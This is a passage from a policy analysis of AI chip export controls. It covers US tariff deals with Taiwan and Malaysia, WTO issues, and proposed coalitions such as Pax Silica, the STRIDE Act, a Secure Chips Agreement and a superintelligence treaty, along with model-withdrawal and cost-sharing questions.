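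His political argument is fair, but his legal one is weak. The agreement is not in force, and even if it were, Article 7.4 would allow additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. The joint statement limits only the reciprocal tariff, which no longer exists. Malaysia did not get the ceiling on all American duties that it would have needed.

Malaysia does not appear to have withdrawn its own permit requirement for exporting American AI chips since the Court's decision. It introduced the rule in July 2025, three months before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it, although Malaysia may have introduced it partly to help the negotiations. Malaysia also wanted to keep importing chips for its data centres, which gave it a reason to keep the rule after the emergency tariffs ended.

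### Did the promises still earn anything?

In June 2026, Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, said he hoped the United States would honour the agreement as it moved its tariffs to other laws, according to CNA's *美301調查* (2026). Taiwan's cabinet had already claimed that its commitments had earned it a better rate than Japan or South Korea, which, if true, would mean that part of the bargain outlasted the original tariffs.

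The advantage was at most 2.5 percentage points, however, and export controls may have had nothing to do with it. Taiwan and Malaysia had both promised to ban imports made with forced labour, which was the official reason for the new tariffs. Washington also proposed a 10% rate for the EU, which has adopted its own ban, so the lower rate was probably a reward for labour commitments.

Taiwan has a better chance of relief from the semiconductor tariff, which falls under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a national security law that the ruling did not affect. In its summary, USTR promises Taiwan preferential treatment on this tariff, "taking into account" its security alignment. Linking export controls to the semiconductor tariff makes more sense than linking them to general tariffs, because the same industry would get the benefit and bear the cost of the controls. The link would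 also be harder for a court to undo.

Even if the new general tariffs bring Malaysia into negotiations, they may make other partners less cooperative. AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026) reports objections from Japan, whose controls on chipmaking equipment the United States badly needs, and from Australia, whose trade minister called the increases "completely unjustified".

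### Coercion and lopsided duties

Critics can reasonably call these deals coercive. Washington raised a tariff, then offered to reduce it or leave it unchanged if the other government changed its laws. In the model, removing a penalty has the same effect as granting a reward of equal size. In practice, a government that signs under pressure has less reason to enforce the deal, and Washington can't easily detect poor enforcement of a chip permit. International law does not usually treat economic pressure as grounds for voiding a treaty, so the coercion is mainly a problem for compliance.

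The duties are also one-sided. All ten paragraphs of Article 5.2 of Taiwan's agreement impose obligations on Taiwan. Neither agreement requires the United States to consult its partner before changing an export control, or to keep restricting a sale that the partner has given up. A Taiwanese firm could turn down a Chinese customer and later see an American firm get a licence to supply that customer.

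Lin replies that Taiwan chose this arrangement and helped to design it. He describes the agreement as a shared effort to tie Taiwan more closely to American-led security networks. That is plausible for Taiwan, which depends on American support against China, but this dependence also means it is not in a strong position to refuse. The argument is much weaker for Malaysia, which has no comparable security tie to the United States and trades heavily with China.

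Both governments also gave up some control over their China policy. If Taiwan signs a new bilateral trade agreement or a digital trade agreement with China, the United States may end its own deal with Taiwan and restore its tariffs. Lin notes that "new" exempts Taiwan's 2010 economic agreement with China, and that "bilateral" leaves room for regional pacts that include China. Malaysia's version has no list of countries, so Washington could decide later which ones threaten its essential interests. Both partners must also match certain American import restrictions on other countries when Washington notifies them, though they have some room to negotiate.

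These extra demands are counterproductive for export controls. Washington could have limited the agreement to chips, equipment and re-exports. Asking for more makes the agreement harder to reach and gives opponents in both legislatures more reasons to vote against it.

### Equal treatment under world trade rules

World Trade Organization rules generally require a member that lowers a duty for one member to lower it for all of them. An American tariff of 15% on a Taiwanese chair and 19% on an identical Malaysian one breaks that rule unless an exception applies. Malaysia and Taiwan have a similar problem, since both promised to cut duties on American goods but not on those of other members.

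The exception for free trade agreements probably does not apply. It requires both sides to remove duties on substantially all trade between them, and the United States would keep a tariff on most goods from both partners. Malaysia's trade ministry also distinguishes its deal from a full free trade agreement.

The WTO's national security exception is a better defence for the export controls than for the tariffs. A government can credibly argue that AI chips have military uses, but would struggle to explain why its security requires a higher duty on chairs. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings have not become binding.

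An older case, closer to a tariff preference for good conduct, involved extra tariff cuts that the EU gave to twelve developing countries that were fighting drug trafficking. India challenged the scheme at the WTO, and in 2004 the Appellate Body ruled against it, largely because the list of beneficiaries was closed and there were no objective criteria by which other countries could qualify. The decision concerned special rules for developing countries, so it would not make a preference for Taiwan lawful. But it suggests that published conditions, open to any developing country that meets them, would be easier to defend than private deals.

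Nobody is likely to stop the United States through the WTO at present. The legal problem matters more for other potential coalition members. The EU and Japan rely on the equal-treatment rule to protect their own exporters, so they would probably hesitate to offer such tariff preferences.

### How to make a tariff promise last

A tariff cut can influence a government only if the government expects to keep it by complying with export controls and to lose it by selling restricted chips. Malaysia has little reason to expect either. It could face a 28% tariff over forced labour and excess capacity however well it polices AI chips, and the Court removed the original tariff without Malaysia having done anything. Malaysian officials deciding whether to hire more export inspectors would therefore have little reason to consider American tariffs.

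Congress could improve on this by writing a tariff preference into law, with conditions limited to export controls and a ceiling that also covers other tariffs. The courts would then have no reason to strike it down for lack of presidential authority. CoCom's partners learned under section 5(k) that officials can withhold statutory benefits. But a lower tariff would be harder to withhold quietly, because customs officers charge the duty printed in the tariff schedule, whereas licensing officers must judge each application.

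## Designs for a standing coalition on AI exports

Licensing and tariff deals commit each partner to the United States but not to the other partners. Taiwan's agreement does not require it to tell Japan when it refuses a sale, and Malaysia's does not assure it that its neighbours will also restrict sales. Members of a standing coalition would agree in advance on what to control, how to change the control list and what to do when a member sells a controlled item. Proposals for such a coalition differ widely, mostly because they are meant to serve different purposes.

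### Three purposes

A coalition can try to hold back a rival, to prevent anyone from misusing AI, or to enforce a safety agreement that the rival has joined. A coalition against China would refuse chips to a Chinese company with a secure data centre and thorough safety tests, but supply them to a careless company in a friendly country with no AI regulator. A coalition against misuse would do the opposite. Under a safety agreement that included China, both companies could have chips if inspectors could see how they used them.

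Proposals for a "CoCom 2.0" of equipment suppliers aim to hold China back, while *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) aims to reduce the dangers of AI itself. It proposes that countries with certified AI regulation refuse certain trade with countries that lack certification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until they could do so safely. Pax Silica, the American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain, already exists, but its purpose is the least clear of these.

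| Design | Members | What it controls | How the list changes | How members check compliance | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom 2.0 and the STRIDE Act | Six supplier countries | Chipmaking equipment, later the wider supply chain | Periodic review; no voting rule | Joint monitoring; US assessments | Toolmakers, perhaps offset by trade benefits |
| Pax Silica | 25 countries by August 2026 | Nothing directly | No list | No checks | Sponsors of each project |
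| Trager's certification scheme | Countries with certified AI regulation | AI inputs sent to uncertified countries; AI-based goods from them | An international body sets the standards | The body reviews national regulation | Traders on both sides |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers and certified buyers | Large quantities of the best AI chips | An AI agency shapes the safety conditions | Chip registry, audits, features on chips | Chip companies and uncertified buyers |
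| Superintelligence agreement | United States and China first, then nearly everyone | AI training, chips and some research | A council that the two countries lead | Inspections, chip tracking, intelligence | AI developers, chip owners and investors |

### A small group of equipment suppliers

Just Security proposes that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan form a voluntary group to control chipmaking equipment. The *STRIDE Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would task American diplomats with organising a similar group. They would seek common controls on equipment, its critical parts, servicing, chip design software, and materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which lithography machines print. Governments would also share information about buyers and work together to prevent backfilling.

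The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *STRIDE Act*. It does not seem to have advanced since, and *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, does not list it among the chip bills then expected to join the annual defence bill.

Neither the bill nor Just Security's article proposes a voting rule. If all six countries had to agree, any of them could block a new control, as in Wassenaar. If a majority could decide, four countries that make no lithography machines could stop Dutch sales without losing any sales of their own. One compromise would require consent only from the countries whose firms make the item, while the others promise not to backfill. For most machines, that would mean two or three governments. The Dutch could still refuse to control their own machines, so the others would have to persuade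 or pay them.

If Japan began licensing exports of etching tools to a Chinese factory that the group had agreed to cut off, the STRIDE Act as introduced would let the secretary of state determine that Japan's measures do not "fully prevent" the transfer of technology and explain their shortcomings. The secretary would then ask the Commerce Department to convene a board, which would have 21 days from the determination to act on a plan. The secretary would also recommend ways to apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese technology and name Japanese companies for the Entity List. The Dutch and Korean governments would have no formal role, even if their own firms had lost sales to the factory.

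The bill also has no procedure for cases in which the United States is the seller. Under CoCom, any member could object to an American sale. A group would probably not last if it disciplined Japan for selling an etching tool but could not discuss American sales of Nvidia's H200.

The STRIDE Act, as introduced, consists mostly of duties and penalties, although Just Security presents it as offering allies "carrots". The closest it comes to an incentive is a plan for "trusted supplier networks", which might steer orders towards members. Just Security would take the real incentives from trade agreements like Taiwan's.

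The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says agreement is difficult because even allies that share the long-term worry about China do not want to be the first to give up its market. Just Security replies that common rules would put American, Japanese and Dutch companies on equal terms, and that an ally that adopts matching controls is asserting its sovereignty rather than giving it up.

That is a good answer to a government that fears rivals will undercut its firms, but a poor one to the Dutch, who disagree about what to deny. Just Security proposes slowing China's production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, because dependence on Chinese chips could let Beijing coerce other countries. The Nexperia affair supports this worry. But toolmakers would lose the most sales from limits on ordinary chip production. A coalition on AI does not need to control ordinary chips, and it would be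 much easier to form without that goal.

### What Pax Silica members have promised

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 members, according to ITIF, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers investment, minerals, energy, data centres and unfair trade practices, but mentions neither export controls nor China. It comes closest to export controls where members "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies. Members also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

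Ten members went slightly further on November 15, 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and shared definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. It creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. The shared definitions could lead to a common control list, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the governments most needed for such a list, did not sign.

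Singapore's experience shows how little membership offers either side when the US government thinks a member is letting chips through. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips sent there. The declaration gave Singapore no right to a hearing and gave the US government no means of enforcement beyond existing American law.

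*Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, objects that the group's founding declaration is non-binding and introduces no new semiconductor policies. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge, presents flexibility as an advantage. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), he says he wants "tangible projects" and mentions $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the State Department has always described Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors, so it may be unfair to judge it as a control regime.

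Some of the projects could still help with controls. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the Panama project as cargo verification. A coalition needs this in transit ports, though the known chip-smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. The article also reports that a $250 million fund has been proposed and that it is unclear who would finance and monitor these commitments.

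Members already face some opposition. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. They are therefore annoying Beijing without getting the benefit of an actual export control. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

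### Trade limits tied to safety certification

Trager and his co-authors propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual AI systems. It would judge whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if the goods' supply chain included AI, and refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The design draws on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

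Suppose India is certified and starts selling AI chips to an uncertified country. If both trade rules are conditions of certification, as the proposal allows, India loses its certificate. Other members then stop selling it chips and buying its AI-based goods, as they would with any uncertified country, so they don't have to devise a separate penalty. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked similarly.

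The import ban is the difficult part. In 2023 a customs officer might have been able to tell which products depended on AI. Now that AI writes so much software, a ban on goods with AI in their supply chain could cover most of what a modern economy exports. Members might enforce it against a small country but would be very unlikely to stop buying American software or Chinese electronics. The export ban is more credible because it covers a few products with few makers.

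The proposal's answer is that governments already accept international standards in the industries it borrows from, and that certification could develop as they agree on AI's risks and on minimum rules. The anti-money-laundering body is the most encouraging example, because banks become wary of countries on its lists. But it has never listed the United States or China, so it offers little evidence about how certification would work against the countries that matter most for AI.

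### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield limits the conditional trade to chips. He draws on nuclear history. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and reinforced it about a decade later with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of the treaty makes nuclear exports conditional on the agency's safeguards, which check that material stays in peaceful use. In his design, a new international AI agency would develop safeguards for the largest AI training runs, and only countries that complied could buy large quantities of the best AI chips.

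He would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. A registry would record each advanced chip and its owner. It could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder would be responsible for its chips until it recorded a transfer, and auditors would check random samples.
3. New chips would need security features. These might include location checks, limits on linking chips into large clusters, or a processor that slows the chip unless it receives regular approval.
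4. Suppliers would withhold large quantities of chips from countries outside the system.

The scope is narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that the chips concerned make up under 1% of high-end chips and about 0.00026% of all chips. Supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear trade. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59.

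If a certified buyer such as Saudi Arabia began reselling chips to an uncertified country, auditors would trace the missing chips to their last recorded holder, and suppliers would then refuse to sell Saudi Arabia the next generation. That threat is believable because buyers cannot stockpile chips that have not been made yet. Suppliers are much harder to discipline. If Taiwan sold to an uncertified country, the other members could stop sending it chipmaking machines, but that would cut off the source of most of their own advanced chips. The agreement would therefore control buyers fairly well but depend on about five supplier countries complying voluntarily.

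Belfield expects critics to call the arrangement arrogant and unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, because some countries would decide who may have a powerful technology. He also expects China to see it as hostile. He replies that the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas his agreement would let it regain access by proving that it complied. The US government has since allowed some H200 sales to China without a safety condition, so the contrast is less clear than it was in 2024.

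A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that Washington would honour the offer. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its usual safeguards condition, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Suppliers that can waive the rules for a friend can also find reasons to refuse a rival that meets them. An American official who wants to keep China behind would not see a safety certificate as a reason to sell it chips.

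Belfield's reply on smuggling is also less convincing now. He describes diversion as relatively small and says existing controls already create the incentive for it. Given the scale of the alleged Super Micro scheme, a coalition would need a working registry before making any promises about who could have chips.

### An agreement that includes China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, propose using export controls to support a treaty with China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing AI.

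Owners of more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The usage formula for cloud audits helps explain this threshold. Sixteen chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, could pass 10²² operations in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach the banned level. Small groups of chips could therefore evade monitoring but not carry out a banned run in any useful time.

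The coalition would track new chips from the factory and use power-consumption data, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence to search for existing ones. It would also control exports of chips and the inputs needed to make them. These controls would resemble today's, but China would help to enforce them against countries that refused to join.

If South Korea sold chips to a company that kept them in an unregistered building, inspectors might notice from production records that some were missing. The coalition could respond with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt the project if it was working towards superintelligence. No one could do much to punish the United States or China, so if either cheated, the other's main threat would be to resume its own training. This is the threat of collapse in the earlier model, and it deters cheating only if both governments prefer the agreement to returning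 to a race. The proposal supports each government's independent efforts to check on the other, so that neither has to rely on an international inspector it distrusts.

The proposal concedes that the political will does not exist, and that the agreement would end the American lead and could expose secrets to inspectors. But it argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that stopping unilaterally would gain the United States only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. It therefore recommends building up the agreement in stages. A government that puts the risk far below 10% will not find this persuasive, and the disagreement is then about how dangerous AI is rather than about export controls.

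Current controls could make such a treaty easier or harder. They have probably kept Chinese chip output small, which leaves fewer chips to find. But smuggled chips don't appear in legitimate records, and their owners would have good reason not to declare them. Controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would leave the coalition with fewer foreign suppliers through which to track production. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes chips more likely to spread and today's supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

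### Machines, chips, cloud access or models

The best item to control depends partly on whether a supplier can change its mind after a sale.

| Item | What the buyer gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Many years of chip production | Partly, by ending repairs | Ordinary factories use many of the same machines |
| AI chips | A few years of computing | Only by refusing new ones, unless chips have remote controls | Resale |
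| Cloud access | Computing for the length of a contract | Yes | Finding out who the customer really is |
| Model weights | A permanent copy of an AI model | No | Theft and free publication |
| Access to a model | Answers while the account is open | Yes | Users who hide their identity |

A coalition that wants to hold China back for a decade should concentrate on equipment, because one machine can make chips for many years. A coalition that wants to prevent misuse has more reason to control cloud services and models, because a criminal group doesn't need a chip factory or its own data centre. A safety treaty needs control over chips, because they are easier to count than lines of code.

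Export law has only recently begun to cover cloud access. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies narrows that exemption without abolishing it. Partners would struggle to copy the rule, because their catch-all controls are mostly narrower than America's. Until they change their laws, a Chinese customer that loses access to an American-supplied data centre can look for one with chips from another country, though few non-American suppliers could currently provide enough good chips.

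Weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some weights, but with limited effect against a skilled spy. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Chinese companies also publish the weights of capable models, so denying a partner an American model weaker than these achieves little.

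### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

A government can cut off access to a model almost at once if the developer runs it on its own servers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the administration's wider arrangements for new models as a de facto licensing system.

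For 19 days, any foreign company that had built its products around those models had to use something else. A chip ban would not have had this effect, because a data centre in London keeps the processors it has already bought. The Pax Silica Declaration gave the British government no right to advance notice or consultation. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that on June 25, while the models were still unavailable, a senior American official was promoting an international "shared commitment" on the future of AI.

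The episode reduces the value of model access as a reward. A partner that accepts controls on its toolmakers in return for the best American AI could lose that AI in an afternoon, for reasons unrelated to its conduct. It might prefer to develop a national model or run a Chinese one whose weights nobody can take back. It could also ask to hold American weights in its own data centres, but each additional copy would be another target for thieves.

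Safety testing raises a separate problem. Conner notes that the administration has not published its framework for new models, and it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British or Japanese officials could not examine a model their own citizens will use. The certification schemes would also be less effective, because an international agency cannot judge the safety of systems it is not allowed to test.

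A coalition could reduce these problems with a few modest rules. Members might promise to consult before withdrawing a model from one another, except in an emergency, and to explain an emergency withdrawal within days. They could share test results even when they did not share the model. They would also need to agree to the familiar ban on backfilling, so that no member's companies would offer an equally dangerous substitute. Washington needs partners less for controlling models than for controlling chipmaking machines, because most of the leading developers outside China are American, so it is also less likely to accept such rules.

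### Sharing the costs

The supplier proposals cover what members should stop selling in much more detail than who should pay for it. In the earlier model, an ally that values denial at 3 needs a benefit of 6 to hold back from selling in a single round. A leader that values denial at 12 gains 7 if both countries hold back rather than sell, so it could pay the ally the full 6 and still gain 1.

Real compensation would be expensive. By the estimate cited earlier, the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If a third of that would have been profit, ASML would lose $3 billion, twelve times the proposed Pax Silica fund. Politicians might also struggle to explain why taxpayers should compensate one of Europe's richest companies.

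A compensation fund would therefore have to be selective. It could pay only for items the group had newly restricted, and base the amount on a company's sales before anyone began discussing the control, so firms could not claim for orders they invented or rushed. Suppose a smaller toolmaker loses $100 million a year in profit. The fund might pay half of that in the first year and reduce the payment by $10 million a year until it reached zero. The company would receive $150 million over five years, which would give it time to find other customers. Governments could contribute according to how much they wanted the control, so Washington would usually pay the most.

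Joint purchasing would create new customers for the Dutch, Japanese and American equipment suppliers that had given up Chinese sales, instead of compensating them for lost profit. Carmakers and governments in member countries could commit to buying ordinary chips from factories outside China, even at somewhat higher prices. Chipmakers would then have a reason to build those factories and order machines from these suppliers. Pax Silica could help, since its members already say they want to address overcapacity and reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers. Chip buyers would bear the cost, and they would have to keep their commitment when Chinese chips became cheap.

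Mutual aid would address the fear of retaliation, which neither a fund for toolmakers nor a chip-buying agreement would remove. If China stopped exporting a mineral to Japan, other members could release stocks and share their own supplies. If China boycotted Dutch food, they could lower their duties on that food. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in its own name in 2021, China blocked much of Lithuania's trade. Taiwan set a small precedent for mutual aid by buying about 20,000 bottles of Lithuanian rum that had been bound for China and announcing a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit.

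Taiwan offered that help after the pressure had begun, and the larger sums were promises of future investment rather than replacement sales. A coalition would do better to agree on stockpiles and contributions beforehand, because a target will press the member it expects the others to abandon. Neither the STRIDE Act as introduced nor the Pax Silica Declaration contains such a commitment.
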